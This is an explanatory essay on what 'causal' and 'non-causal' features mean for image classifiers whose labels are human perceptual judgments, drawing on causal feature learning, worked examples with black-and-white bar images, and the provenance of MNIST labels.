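# What counts as a causal feature when image labels are human perceptual judgments

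## How image labels are made, and why every predictive pattern can seem to cause them

An image classifier is a program that takes a picture and returns a label, such as "cow" or "camel". Most classifiers today are neural networks. A training procedure adjusts the many numbers inside the network until its answers fit a large collection of labeled pictures. In most image datasets, people called annotators make the labels by looking at the pictures and answering a question about them.

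Networks trained in this way pick up patterns that people do not notice. Some researchers call these patterns "non-causal" and say they are why a tiny change to a picture can so easily make a network give an absurd answer. The term is odd here because an annotator has only the picture to go on, so the picture causes the label, and any pattern in the picture would seem to help cause it. Perhaps "non-causal" just means "not used by human perception". Whether it does depends on how the labels were made.

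### From the scene to the label

Suppose someone photographs a cow in a pasture. The photographer picks a lens, an aperture (the size of the opening that lets in light) and an exposure time. Light from the cow and the grass falls on the sensor, and the camera turns it into a grid of numbers, the pixels. Software then sharpens, resizes and compresses the picture, usually as a JPEG, which saves space by discarding fine detail. Later an annotator sees the picture on a screen, reads the question "Which animal is this?" and answers "cow". The dataset stores that answer as the label.

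Drawing the causal arrows requires a definition of cause. *Causality matters in medical imaging* (Castro, Walker and Glocker, 2020) uses a common one, under which A is a direct cause of B if forcing A to take different values changes how likely B is, with all else held constant. Forcing a value is called an intervention. In the paper's example, sunlight damages skin cells and also raises vitamin D. A person's vitamin D level therefore predicts the damage, but intervening on it with vitamin D tablets would not change the damage. Sunlight is a confounder here, meaning a common cause of two things that makes one predict the other.

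For the photograph, arrows run to the pixels from the cow, the pasture, and the camera and its software. An arrow then runs from the pixels to the annotator's answer, and another from the answer to the stored label. No arrow runs backwards, because changing the label to "horse" would not change the picture. No arrow runs directly from the cow to the answer either, because the annotator saw only the photograph. The labelling function is the rule that takes an image to an answer. Nobody can write it down, and researchers learn about it only by showing people pictures. It is specific to a question and a set of viewing conditions, so asking "What is in the background?" would get a different answer to the same photograph.

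Machine-learning researchers sort prediction problems by the direction of these arrows. In a causal task, one predicts an effect from its cause, such as the annotator's answer from the photograph. In an anticausal task, one predicts a cause from its effect. The standard example, from *On Causal and Anticausal Learning* (Schölkopf, Janzing and colleagues, 2012), is recognizing a handwritten digit from its image, because the writer's intention to write a 7 causes the image of a 7.

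Researchers disagree about the causal direction between ordinary photographs and their labels. *Invariant Risk Minimization* (Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues, 2019) ends with a dialogue between two graduate students. One of them, Eric, argues that image classification is mostly causal, because the machine has to imitate people who produce labels from pixels. Chaibub Neto (2020), in *Causality-aware counterfactual confounding adjustment for feature representations learned by deep models*, argues that the animal causes the pixels, because pixels cannot cause a cow. *Nonlinear Invariant Risk Minimization* (2021) lists both views and adds a third, in which hidden variables in nature cause both the image and the label.

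Much of this disagreement is about what "label" refers to. Eric uses it for the annotator's answer, while Chaibub Neto uses it for the animal. Chaibub Neto grants that looking at a picture causes a person to label it, but treats this as a separate process from the one that produced the picture. *Domain Generalization using Causal Matching* (Mahajan, Tople and Sharma, 2021) includes both processes in one diagram. The object and its image derive from a true label, and a separate recorded label depends on the features that people use to classify the object.

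### Patterns that predict the label

A feature is any function of the pixels, such as whether the picture contains a horizontal bar or how bright its top left corner is on average. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues, 2019) defines a feature as a function f that assigns a number to every picture, such as a score for how furry the picture looks. A feature is predictive if its value carries information about the label, as furriness does when the classes are cats and cars. For two classes, coded y = +1 and y = −1, and a feature scaled to have mean 0 and variance 1, the paper measures usefulness as the average of y · f(x) over the pictures x in the data. If the classes are equally common and a feature that takes only the values +1 and −1 matches the label in nine pictures out of ten, the average is 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8. For a feature unrelated to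 the label, it is 0.

This measure does not refer to what people can see. Ilyas and colleagues remark that "ears" are no more natural to a classifier than any other equally predictive feature.

Cameras and their software add many features to images that people can hardly see. In *Invisible Shortcuts*, Stojnić, Ramos and colleagues (2026) examined about 40 million web images that still carried their camera data. Pictures with captions about football tended to have longer focal lengths than pictures with captions about plots of land, presumably because photographers stand a long way from the players. The match is then a confounder. It leads the photographer to use a long lens, which leaves slight traces in the pixels, and the visible shapes of the players and ball would lead an annotator to answer "football", so the lens traces predict the answer.

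Such links can matter even when they are weak. In ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs used to train networks, Stojnić and colleagues measured the association between a picture's class and its JPEG settings on a scale from 0 to 1. It was 0.047 in the version with 1,000 classes and 0.067 in a larger version, and networks trained on the larger version were more sensitive to compression. The two versions also differ in other ways, so the researchers' controlled experiment is better evidence. They recompressed the pictures with 22 combinations of settings, linked each class to one combination with a probability that they varied, and trained a new network each time. Weak links did no noticeable harm. Strong links lowered accuracy on the original test pictures but raised it on test pictures with the same pairing of class and compression, because the network was partly using compression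 to predict the class. The recompressed pictures kept their old labels, which assumes that an annotator would give the same answer at every setting.

An earlier study, *Processing and acquisition traces in visual encoders* (Ramos, Stojnić and colleagues, 2025), had already found these traces in many networks. It tested 47. Even with 95% of each picture masked, so that hardly any of the subject remained, a simple classifier could name the camera's maker more than 20% of the time using any of the networks trained on pairs of images and text. Chance was 11%.

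### Adversarial perturbations and the charge of "non-causal"

An adversarial perturbation is a small change to an image, computed to change a network's answer and expected to leave people's answers the same. For example, adding a grain too faint to see to the photograph of the cow might make the network answer "camel". To explain why this works so easily, Ilyas and colleagues separate robust from non-robust features. A robust feature still predicts the right label after an adversary has made whichever permitted change to each picture hurts that feature most. A useful non-robust feature predicts the label in ordinary data, but the adversary can cancel or reverse the correlation. For instance, a stripe pattern far too faint to see might be slightly stronger in cow pictures than in camel pictures, and an equally faint change could reverse that difference. In one of their experiments, networks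 trained on pictures in which only non-robust features matched the labels still classified ordinary photographs well. They conclude that vulnerability to perturbations is a "human-centric phenomenon", since in standard training non-robust features can matter as much as robust ones.

Other researchers explain the same facts causally. Zhang, Gong and colleagues (2021), in *CausalAdv*, attribute the problem to networks relying too much on spurious correlations between the label and "style", their name for all the causes of a picture that are irrelevant to the task. In their causal diagram, content and style both cause the picture, but only content causes the label. Style still becomes informative about the label once the picture is given, because different mixtures of content and style could have produced the same picture, and knowing the style narrows down the content. Tang, Tao and Zhang (2021),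 in *Adversarial Visual Robustness by Causal Intervention*, likewise propose that non-robust features are spurious correlations due to "related but non-causal features". Their example is a network that recognises the digit 1 by counting vertical edges, and they ask why human vision ignores features that a much simpler system can exploit.

The reasons that Zhang and colleagues give for their diagram start from people. Perturbations usually have no effect on human decisions, so it is "reasonable to assume" that they act on nuisance factors, meaning factors that do not cause the label. But the diagram has no arrow from the picture to the label, whereas a human decision about a picture is exactly such an arrow. Once that arrow is in place, the following argument becomes available:

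1. The annotator's answer depends on the scene only through the pixels.
2. A faint pattern, such as a compression trace, is part of the pixels.
3. The faint pattern predicts the annotator's answer.
4. Therefore the faint pattern is a cause of the annotator's answer.

If this argument is sound, it applies to every predictive feature of every picture that an annotator has labelled by eye. Every such feature would be causal, so a network that relied on faint patterns would be relying on causes of the label, as the critics recommend. The diagnosis of Zhang and colleagues and of Tang and colleagues would then be false for the datasets they had in mind, unless they mean something different by "causal".

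### The doubtful step and the intervention test

The premises are hard to fault. An annotator's mood or attention may add noise, but neither adds information about the cow. The doubtful step is from "the whole image causes the answer" to "each predictive feature of the image causes the answer". If the image is a cause, some change to it would change the answer, but we can't infer which changes would. If annotators judged entirely by the animal's outline, their answers would still depend on the pixels and nothing else in the scene, but a compression trace could predict those answers without affecting them.

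Pixels constitute an image's features rather than causing them. In *Visual Causal Feature Learning*, Chalupka, Perona and Eberhardt (2014) compare this to the way atoms constitute a table. Nobody can change a feature without changing pixels, so saying that the pixels caused a label leaves open which of their features made the difference. A red brick breaks a window because of its weight and speed, not its colour. Philosophers of mind have long debated a question of this form. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mental Causation* describes it as the question of how something mental could cause what it does "*qua* mental", that is, because of its mental properties and not just its physical ones.

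One can test for causation by changing the image, holding the scene and the annotator fixed, and seeing whether the annotator's answer changes. Castro and colleagues apply this test to the whole image, and conclude that it causes the annotation if editing it beforehand could have made the annotation different. The same test can show whether a single predictive feature causes the label or is only correlated with it.

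Chalupka and colleagues base their formal definition of a visual cause on this kind of manipulation. They use a barometer to show that whether something counts as a cause depends on the outcome in question. A barometer's needle predicts the weather, but moving it doesn't change the weather. Seeing the needle, however, may well cause someone to pack an umbrella.

Machine learning researchers often cannot intervene because, as Bell and Wang (2024) note in *The Pragmatic Frames of Spurious Correlations in Machine Learning*, they usually have only a static snapshot of data. Human perceptual labels are an exception because anyone can edit the image and ask for a new label, though some smaller practical difficulties remain. An annotator may remember the first version, so it is safer to show the two versions to different people from the same pool and compare how often each group gives each answer.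 Features also share pixels, so an edit aimed at one will usually disturb others. The result also depends on the size of the edit, so any conclusion about a feature's effect applies only to some range of changes. A light recompression of the cow photograph would probably change nobody's answer, while one heavy enough to break the cow into blocks might.

### The proposal and what could defeat it

The test suggests a deflationary reading of "non-causal", in which calling a predictive image feature non-causal means that human perception does not use it, so changing the feature would not change annotators' answers. The term would then describe the annotators rather than a deeper layer of reality that networks miss.

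Some published usage comes close to this. Mahajan and colleagues call certain features causal because people use them to label the class. *From Dependence to Causation* (2016) instead uses "causal" for features that bring about an object's presence in the scene, as a road does for a car, and "anticausal" for features that the object brings about, such as its shadow. Bell and Wang surveyed 287 machine-learning papers on "spurious" correlations, a word that in statistics means non-causal. Only 12 of the papers explained it in terms of causality, while 53 appealed to what a human would use and 126 to a correlation's failure to hold in new data. The proposal is therefore a claim about what "non-causal" can defensibly mean when the labels are perceptual judgments, rather than a report of what everyone means by it, and three things could defeat that claim.

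These faint patterns may influence viewers' answers even when viewers don't notice them, especially if the picture is ambiguous or seen only briefly. If the patterns do change answers, they are causes of the label by the intervention test, and the assumption that perturbations don't affect human decisions is wrong to that extent.

The label may also stand for a fact about the animal rather than the annotator's response. When an annotator mistakes a yak for a cow, the dataset records the response accurately, but most users would still call the label wrong because they wanted to know what the animal was. Editing a photograph doesn't change the animal. If the label is the fact, the cow's outline therefore fails the intervention test just as the compression trace does, since both are effects of the scene and the camera. People plainly use the outline, so a feature could be non-causal and still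 be used by human perception. Arjovsky and colleagues place causation between the real-world concepts that the camera captures, and treat correlations that stay the same across circumstances as a proxy for it. On that view, the word "causal" could distinguish the outline from the trace in a way that does not depend on human vision.

Finally, a label may come from a source other than the image. A dermatologist can rate a photograph of a mole as "benign", "suspicious" or "malignant", and editing the photograph could change that rating. Castro and colleagues contrast this with a label from a biopsy, in which a laboratory examines tissue from the same mole. Editing the photograph does not change the laboratory's result, so the visible shape and colour that the dermatologist uses do not cause that label either.

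## Two kinds of bars in an image: telling a cause of an answer from a correlate

We can check whether the intervention test sorts features correctly by trying it on pictures where somebody has fixed in advance which features are causes. Chalupka and colleagues devised such a case using small grids of black and white pixels. A picture may contain a vertical bar (a complete column of black pixels), a horizontal bar (a complete row), both or neither, along with other scattered pixels. Each picture is followed by a behaviour T, which is either 1 or 0. *Automated Macro-scale Causal Hypothesis Formation Based on Micro-scale Observation* (Chalupka, 2017) suggests that T could record whether a neuron fires well above its usual rate within half a second of the picture.

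Two hidden variables, H1 and H2, stand for facts about the scene. When H1 is 1, the picture I contains a vertical bar, and when H2 is 1, it contains a horizontal bar. The picture influences T, and H1 also influences T independently of the picture. For example, H1 might be the presence of a tree, which puts a vertical shape in the picture and also makes a rustling sound that the viewer hears.

### Seeing a bar and painting one in

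Suppose that H1 and H2 are independent fair coins, and that

P(T = 1) = 0.1 + 0.5 (if the picture contains a horizontal bar) + 0.3 (if H1 = 1).

Someone who only watches will find that T = 1 follows 65% of the pictures with a vertical bar and 35% of those without one, so the vertical bar is a useful predictor. Chalupka and colleagues then consider a manipulation, written man(I = i), which replaces the picture with picture i and leaves the hidden variables as they were. The observed and manipulated probabilities differ only in how they weight the hidden states H, over which both sums run:

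P(T | I = i) = Σ P(T | I = i, H) · P(H | I = i)

P(T | man(I = i)) = Σ P(T | I = i, H) · P(H)

A vertical bar that appears without editing shows that H1 is 1, but one that an editor paints in gives no information about H1, which is still 1 in half of cases and so adds 0.15 on average.

| Picture | P(T = 1) when observed | P(T = 1) after manipulation |
|---|---|---|
| No bar | 0.1 | 0.25 |
| Vertical bar only | 0.4 | 0.25 |
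| Horizontal bar only | 0.6 | 0.75 |
| Both bars | 0.9 | 0.75 |

Chalupka and colleagues use these two sets of probabilities to sort all possible pictures in two ways. The observational partition groups pictures with the same P(T | I), and the causal partition groups those with the same P(T | man(I)). Here there are four observational classes and two causal ones. The visual cause of T, written C, is the variable that indicates a picture's causal class. In this example, C is whether the picture contains a horizontal bar.

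The spurious correlate, S, numbers the observational classes within each causal class. Here, S is whether there is a vertical bar, if we number the classes in the same order within both causal classes. The definition doesn't fix the order, so S could also be whether there is exactly one kind of bar. Either way, C and S are both yes-or-no variables, and together they contain all the information in the picture that helps predict T. Chalupka and colleagues prove that no variable with lower entropy (a measure of average information) can do the same.

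Confounding can account for part of a cause's predictive power. If the two coins agreed 90% of the time instead of being independent, T = 1 would follow 87% of pictures with a horizontal bar and 13% of those without one. The gap would be 74 percentage points, but painting the bar in would still raise the probability of T = 1 by only 50 points. Chalupka and colleagues give a simpler example, in which the picture is either all black or all white and C carries non-causal information that S cannot remove.

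The manipulation acts on the pixels that constitute a bar. Chalupka and colleagues do not count these pixels as causes of the bar, because a cause can be changed independently of its effect, at least to some extent. For example, one can press a light switch and keep the room dark by unscrewing the bulb. But a picture with a whole row of blackened pixels necessarily contains a horizontal bar. In *Desiderata for Representation Learning*, Wang and Jordan (2021) likewise do not give features separate nodes in their causal diagram, since a feature is an exact function of the pixels. They still allow interventions on a feature, which consist of changing the pixels until the feature has the desired value.

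Many sets of pixels give a feature the desired value, so an editor has to choose among them. Chalupka and colleagues require an intervention on C to change C and leave S unchanged. Even with bars, an edit can accidentally change both. Whitening one pixel is enough to break a bar, but whitening the pixel where a horizontal and a vertical bar cross breaks both. Blackening a row to make a horizontal bar may also complete a vertical bar that lacked one pixel.

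### How far observation can replace experiment

In the table, pictures that lead to the same prediction about T also have the same effect on T, so the causal partition merges observational classes but never splits one. The Causal Coarsening Theorem states that this is almost always true. A grid of ten by ten pixels allows 2^100 pictures, but if the theorem applies, an experimenter needs to manipulate only one picture from each of the four observational classes to learn the whole causal partition.

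Setting both weights in the formula to 0.4 produces an exception. T = 1 now occurs for half of the pictures with only a vertical bar and half of those with only a horizontal bar, so these pictures form one observational class. After manipulation, the probability of T = 1 is 0.3 for the vertical bar and 0.7 for the horizontal bar. An experimenter who tested one picture from the class and generalised to the rest would be wrong about every picture with the other kind of bar.

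The original example comes close to this exception. Chalupka and colleagues write that the vertical bar is as strongly correlated with T as the horizontal bar is. With independent fair coins, that requires equal weights, which is the case where the theorem fails. The probabilities in Chalupka's thesis don't fall under this case. There, T = 0 follows all pictures with no bar, 66% of those with only a vertical bar, 33% of those with only a horizontal bar and none with both. Under manipulation, the probability of T = 0 is 83% without a horizontal bar and 17% with one.

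Exceptions are rare in a geometrical sense. If the two weights are the coordinates of a point in a square, equal weights form the diagonal, which has no area. The general proof uses the same idea. Take two pictures that have different effects on T, and suppose that each can occur under every hidden state. The condition that they predict T equally well is a polynomial equation in the probabilities of the hidden states. If it held for all such probabilities, it would hold when one hidden state was certain. There would then be no confounding, so the two pictures would have the same effect in that state, and by the same reasoning in every other state. But then their overall effects would be equal too, contrary to the assumption. The equation therefore fails somewhere, and a polynomial equation that fails somewhere holds only on a set with no volume. There are finitely many pairs of pictures,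 so all the exceptions together have no volume either. (In the bar example each picture reveals its hidden state, so biasing the coins would not break the tie, and one has to vary the weights instead.)

Jiji Zhang pointed out an error in the first version of the theorem, which took the observational partition as given and made a claim about almost all the models that could produce it. The corrected version in Chalupka's thesis instead takes as given the causal partition and a "confounding partition", which groups pictures that are equally probable under each hidden state. The difference matters because two pictures can predict T equally well for two reasons. They may share underlying probabilities, as two pictures with a horizontal bar in different rows do, or different probabilities may happen to balance. Both are exact equalities, and geometry alone does not make either one rarer. Chalupka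 therefore assumes that causal features exist in nature, so only a balance between different probabilities would be a coincidence.

Kinney and Watson (2020), in *Causal Feature Learning for Utility-Maximizing Agents*, add that a result of this kind is significant only if we accept volume as the measure of how probable different arrangements are. Someone can easily produce an exception by deliberately setting both weights to 0.4.

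### An annotator who sees only the picture

An annotator who labels stored photographs has no tree to hear, so H1 can affect T only through the picture. P(T | I, H) then equals P(T | I), and both of the sums above reduce to it, whatever weights they give to the hidden states. So P(T | I) = P(T | man(I)), meaning people label a picture the same way whether it is an unedited photograph or an edited one. The observational and causal partitions therefore coincide. No causal class is subdivided, so S is constant and, strictly by the definitions, there is no spurious correlate.

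It is still easy to build an ordinary correlate that does not cause the answer. Let H1 and H2 agree in 90% of scenes, and let the annotator answer "yes" exactly when the picture contains a horizontal bar. Of 1,000 pictures, about 450 will contain both bars, 450 neither, 50 only a vertical bar and 50 only a horizontal bar. Someone who guesses the answer from the vertical bar will be right about 900 of them. But adding or deleting vertical bars while leaving the horizontal bars alone changes no answers.

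The definitions do not cover this vertical bar. C is now the labelling function itself, since it records how often people give each answer to each picture, and there is no longer an S. To classify the vertical bar, one has to test it as a separate feature, by changing it while holding the horizontal bar fixed.

Wang and Jordan likewise assume that annotators label images solely by looking at them, so nothing confounds the whole image with the label. They also assume that an unobserved common cause of the pixels, such as the design of the image, makes features of the same image correlate. In the bar data, this cause is whatever makes H1 and H2 agree. It links the vertical bar to the horizontal bar, which affects the answer. Fixing the whole image fixes the horizontal bar too, so the common cause has no remaining way to influence the answer. If only the vertical bar is fixed, the horizontal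 bar can still vary with the common cause. Single features can therefore be confounded with the label even when the whole image is not.

Wang and Jordan measure how far a feature is from being spurious by its probability of sufficiency, which is how often adding the feature would produce the label in images that have neither. Adding a dog's face to a picture would produce the label "dog", but adding grass would not, however often dogs stand on grass. The probability of necessity is how often removing the feature would remove the label in images that have both. In the bar data, both probabilities are 1 for the horizontal bar and 0 for the vertical one.

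When Chalupka and colleagues introduce an experiment with handwritten digits and human judges, they write that the digits, like "any standard vision dataset", are "already causal data", because people assigned the labels in an experimental setting. This is right for whole images, as long as annotators learn about the scene only from the picture. It does not carry over to features, because nobody assigned grass to some pictures and sand to others at random.

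Researchers who study how texts affect readers face the same difficulty, because assigning whole texts at random is not enough to show what a particular feature of the text does. In *Causal Inference with Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2024), the texts are biographies of candidates, and a feature of interest may be correlated with the candidate's other characteristics or with the length of the biography. *The Confounder Trap* (2026) distinguishes the effect of documents that have a feature from the effect of the feature itself. If readers receive documents at random, comparing average outcomes is enough to estimate the effect of the documents. In the bar example, showing people a picture with a vertical bar instead of one without raises the share of "yes" answers from 10% to 90%, even though the bar itself has no effect.

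Selecting pictures that already contain a vertical bar is therefore no substitute for painting one in. *Lost in Aggregation* (2026) discusses an extreme form of this mistake, in which "setting" a variable means waiting until it happens to take the desired value, so that pure confounding looks like an effect. *Causal Inference in Natural Language Processing* (2021) proposes a better design for text, in which people are given versions that differ in only one respect. Such versions are hard to make, and *Causal Effect Estimation with Latent Textual Treatments* (2026) warns that steering a text towards one feature is rarely "surgical" and will probably disturb others correlated with it, much as whitening the wrong pixel removes two bars.

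### Bars that always come together

With 90% agreement, about 100 of the 1,000 pictures contain only one kind of bar. The answers in those pictures follow the horizontal bar, so an observer could rule out the vertical bar as a cause without editing any images. *Explaining the Behavior of Black-Box Prediction Algorithms with Causal Learning* (Sani, Malinsky and Shpitser, 2020) uses comparisons of this kind to find which features drive a network's predictions. The method draws no link between a feature and the prediction if the two are independent when certain other features are held fixed.

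If the bars always appear together, the data no longer include those 100 pictures. Every picture then contains both bars or neither, and at least four rules fit all the labels. The annotator might be answering "yes" to a horizontal bar, to a vertical bar, only to both together, or to either. Adding a million labelled pictures like these to the first thousand would not rule out any of the four rules.

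Wang and Jordan describe the general problem, which arises when one pixel is an exact function of the others in all the available images. The difference between that pixel and the function is then zero in every available image, so adding any multiple of it to a rule that fits the data gives a new rule that fits equally well. But the two rules may disagree completely about other images. They think this is also why networks can pick up spurious correlations and fail on new kinds of data. *Causal Estimation with Functional Confounders* (2021) gives the condition that a feature must still vary when the confounding features are held fixed, which the inseparable bars violate. Sani and colleagues exclude such cases by assuming that no feature in their set always implies another.

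Two edited pictures are enough to decide among the four rules, one with only a vertical bar and one with only a horizontal bar:

| Rule for answering "yes" | Vertical bar only | Horizontal bar only |
|---|---|---|
| Horizontal bar | no | yes |
| Vertical bar | yes | no |
| Both together | no | no |
| Either | yes | yes |

The annotators may well have had a definite rule, but nobody could have worked it out from the labels. A network trained on those labels could rely on the vertical bar and make no mistakes until somebody separated the two bars.

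A simulation by Chalupka and colleagues shows that training on edited pictures can help a lot even when the two kinds of bars vary separately. They generated pictures with both kinds of bars and random noise in about 3% of the pixels. Using the theorem, they replaced the observed probabilities with causal ones and trained a small network on them. They then searched for the smallest edit that the network predicted would switch the causal feature on or off, and checked each edit against the true rule. Almost 40% of the first edits failed. They added the edited pictures to the training data with their correct labels, retrained the network and repeated the process. By the twentieth round only about 6% of edits failed, and the edits also changed irrelevant pixels less. The original pictures had presumably contained very few almost-complete bars, so the network had few examples from which to learn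 that a one-pixel gap matters.

### How finely to describe the cause

A picture with a horizontal bar in row 7 can also be described as having "a horizontal bar" or "a bar of some kind". Calling the horizontal bar the cause of the answer picks out one of these true descriptions. Philosophers use the term "proportionality" for the idea that a cause should include enough detail to account for the effect and no more. In Stephen Yablo's example, a pigeon that has learned to peck at anything red pecks at a scarlet triangle. Redness is a better candidate for the cause than scarlet, because the pigeon would have pecked at crimson too. James Woodward gives a version based on interventions, under which a well-chosen cause identifies the changes that would alter the effect and leaves out those that would not. By that standard, "a bar of some kind" is too broad, and "in row 7" is too specific because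 moving the bar to row 8 changes no answers.

Chalupka illustrates the problem with broad descriptions using total cholesterol, which is the sum of two kinds. If one kind causes heart disease and the other prevents it, the effect of lowering total cholesterol depends on which kind falls. The instruction "add a bar" has the same problem. The visual cause C avoids it by definition, since all the pictures in a causal class have the same effect. *Abstracting Causal Models* (2018) similarly allows variables to be grouped only if they "work the same way" under the permitted interventions.

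*Phenomenological Causality* (2022) takes the more pessimistic view that, for real-life variables, the effect of changing a coarse variable often depends heavily on how one changes it, and that it is hard to find any valid consistency condition. Changing an image's background has this problem, since replacing grass with sand may affect people's answers differently from replacing it with a living room. Using single pixels as the variables does not help much because, as Sani and colleagues point out, one pixel may contribute very little to an output while a pattern across many pixels contributes a lot.

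Another problem with the causal partition is that it separates any two pictures whose effects differ, however slightly. If people answered "yes" to 75% of pictures with a thin bar and 75.1% of pictures with a thick one, thickness would be part of the visual cause. Nobody could establish such a difference with ordinary amounts of labelling, because with 100 answers per picture, a share of 75% has a standard error of about 4 percentage points.

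Kinney and Watson press this objection with an example about smoking. In their invented figures, the chance of dying in the third of four age bands is 69.8% for a Marlboro smoker, 70.2% for a smoker of other brands and 94.8% for a non-smoker. The exact rule separates the two groups of smokers, though "smoker" and "non-smoker" would be enough for most purposes. Kinney and Watson therefore take account of what an agent wants by assigning a utility to each combination of habit and age at death. The expected utility is then about 1,772 for smoking Marlboro, 1,729 for smoking other brands and 1,947 for not smoking. Their rule merges two options if both have the highest expected utility or if neither does, so it merges the two groups of smokers.

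The rule works as intended in this case, but it creates only two classes, the best options and all the others. If someone wants as many "yes" answers as possible and has a picture that gets them 75% of the time, the rule would put a picture that gets 74% in the same class as one that gets none. Ignoring differences below some threshold, such as one percentage point, would be a simpler way to sort features into causes and correlates, although someone would have to choose the threshold.

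What counts as a causal feature still depends partly on purpose, even with an exact rule. Chalupka rejects the idea that the world has a single true set of high-level variables. Human vision may group scenes by the faces in them, while an insect might care far more about brightness, edges and motion. This fits the deflationary reading of "non-causal", because the features of a picture that cause its label then depend on who is looking.

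### Pictures near a boundary

The effect of a change can depend on the picture it starts from. Suppose row 4 of a picture is black except for the pixel in column 6. Blackening that pixel completes a horizontal bar and changes the annotator's answer from "no" to "yes". In most other pictures, blackening the same pixel doesn't change the answer.

Human judgments are less clear-cut than a rule about complete rows. Suppose instead that annotators answer "yes" when the darkness of a row, on a scale from 0 to 1, is above 0.5, and that a faint texture raises the darkness by 0.01. The texture then changes the answer only for rows between 0.49 and 0.50. That is one picture in a hundred if the pictures are spread evenly over the scale, and none if every row is below 0.2 or above 0.8. Almost any other faint change that darkened or lightened the row would also change some answers near 0.5. Nearly every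 feature can therefore pass the intervention test for some picture, so whether a feature counts as a cause depends on the range of pictures as well as the size of the change.

A feature that people do use can also fail the test. If a picture has horizontal bars in rows 3 and 8, deleting either one leaves the answer at "yes", and only deleting both changes it. *Explaining Image Classifiers* (Chockler and Halpern, 2024) uses a definition of "actual cause" that can handle this. The definition applies to a particular case, with all the background conditions fixed. Roughly, the candidate and the outcome must both have occurred, changing the candidate (perhaps while holding some other variables at their actual values) must remove the outcome, and no smaller part of the candidate may be enough to do so. When two arsonists each drop a match in a forest that needs only one to burn, the cause of the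 fire is the two matches together. Likewise, the cause of the "yes" is the pair of bars, and each bar is part of that cause.

Wang and Jordan's probabilities average over starting pictures. The faint texture's probability of sufficiency is the share of pictures without it, among those people answer with "no", whose answer would change if it were added. If the darkness of these pictures is spread evenly between 0 and 0.5, that probability is 0.02, compared with 1 for a solid black bar. It depends on the collection of pictures as well as on the annotators. If half of the "no" pictures had a darkness between 0.49 and 0.50, the probability would be 0.5 for the same texture and the same annotators.

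## Handwritten digits: the writer's intention and the reader's answer

In the bar pictures, somebody chose the rule that produced the answer in advance. Handwritten digits have no such rule, and they involve two people, a writer and a reader. Suppose someone writes a 7 on a form, and a scanner turns it into a grid of pixels. Later, someone else looks at the grid and says it shows a 7. If a dataset stores "7" with this image, the label may record either what the writer meant or what the reader saw. These are nearly always the same digit, so researchers can disagree about the causal direction of digit recognition while agreeing about almost every label.

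### The writer, the reader and a hidden factor

Schölkopf and colleagues start with the writer, whose intention to write a 7 causes the image. The way people turn intentions into ink, P(image | intention), should therefore stay the same when the mix of digits changes, but the chance that a given mark was meant as a 7, P(intention | image), should change. Suppose one in ten 7s and three in ten 1s come out as the same slanted stroke with a vague hook at the top, and no other digit does. If 1s and 7s are equally common, a quarter of these strokes are 7s, since 0.1 / (0.1 + 0.3) = 0.25. If 7s are nine times as common as 1s, three quarters are, since 0.09 / (0.09 + 0.03) = 0.75, even though nobody's handwriting has changed. Schölkopf and colleagues therefore recommend modelling how each digit produces images, then using Bayes' rule to infer the digit from the image.

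Schölkopf and colleagues also offer evidence from semi-supervised learning, in which a program trains on some labelled examples and additional unlabelled ones. They assume that the process producing a cause contains no information about the mechanism that turns the cause into its effect. Extra unlabelled images should then be useless if images cause labels, but may help if labels cause images, for instance because images of 7s form a cluster that is visible even without labels. They sorted datasets from earlier studies by causal direction. Among datasets with a numerical target, unlabelled data reduced the error in all seven where they judged the target to be a cause of some of the inputs (p = 0.0156, the lowest value possible with their test on seven datasets). It made no significant difference in the nine where they judged the target to be an effect (p = 0.65). There is less evidence on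 classification, because only one of eight datasets in one comparison and three of 26 in another involved predicting an effect from its cause.

This doesn't settle the question for digits. The sorting was subjective, as Schölkopf and colleagues acknowledge, and it grouped datasets where the label causes the inputs with datasets where something hidden causes both. Unlabelled images could also help if the labels are readers' answers, because reading and writing are not independent. People learn to read from other people's writing and write in order to be read, so clusters of similar images tend to match the categories readers use.

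MNIST is a collection of 70,000 small images of handwritten digits, long a standard test for classifiers. In the dialogue by Arjovsky and colleagues, Irma tells her friend Eric that Schölkopf called it anticausal in a lecture. Eric disagrees. He wants the machine to imitate the human reader, and he points out that several people often label the same image to make the answer as close to deterministic as possible. Voting does this poorly when the image is unclear. With five readers and a majority vote, an image that 90% of people take for a 7 gets that label 99% of the time, but one that 60% take for a 7 gets it only 68% of the time.

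Eric argues that P(answer | image) stays the same even when the mix of images changes, if answers are nearly deterministic and readers everywhere share the same rule. This differs from the writer's case. Readers who saw only the slanted stroke with the vague hook, and didn't know how common 7s were, would presumably give the same answers in both places.

*Nonlinear Invariant Risk Minimization*, which Schölkopf co-wrote, rejects both views and proposes that the image and the label share hidden causes, which it calls the "Agnostic Hypothesis". The paper traces this idea to a discussion of character recognition in *Elements of Causal Inference*, the 2017 textbook by Peters, Janzing and Schölkopf, and cites the same book for the view that the writer's intention causes the image. It treats the two older views as special cases. If labelling adds hardly any error, the label can stand in for the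 hidden factors and in effect causes the image. The image in effect causes the label if it captures the hidden factors with hardly any error, because it can then stand in for them.

The "label" of a handwritten digit can mean the digit the writer intends or the answer a reader later gives. Changing the intention before the digit is written changes the image, and changing the image changes the reader's answer. The three variables therefore form a causal chain, intention → image → answer, with no circle. One argument for the hypothesis mixes the two senses of "label". It claims that changing the image changes the label and changing the label changes the image, and concludes that something else must cause both because causes don't run in circles.

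The chain and the hypothesis also make different predictions. If hidden factors produce the image and the label separately, editing the image while those factors stay fixed should not change the label. But drawing a curve on the scanned 7 from the left end of its top bar round to the stem, so that the top becomes a closed loop, makes readers say 9, even though the writer, the pen and the form are unchanged. So when labels are readers' answers, the diagram needs an arrow from the image to the label. The diagram by Mahajan and colleagues also lacks this arrow, since its recorded label depends on features of the object and not on the picture of it.

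### How MNIST got its labels

The digits in MNIST come from handwriting samples collected by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). Grother's *NIST Special Database 19. NIST Handprinted Forms and Characters Database* lists forms from 3,600 writers, 810,000 character images isolated from those forms, and "ground truth classifications" for the images. That phrase could refer to either the writer's intention or the reader's answer. The writer's intention fits the collection's purpose better, since NIST meant it for research on processing handprinted documents, and someone who processes a form usually wants to know what the person filling it in meant.

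The forms had strings of digits printed next to empty boxes, and the writers copied the strings into the boxes. So a printed 7 caused the writer's intention to write a 7. People also looked at the images of the isolated characters to check their classifications before the labels became final.

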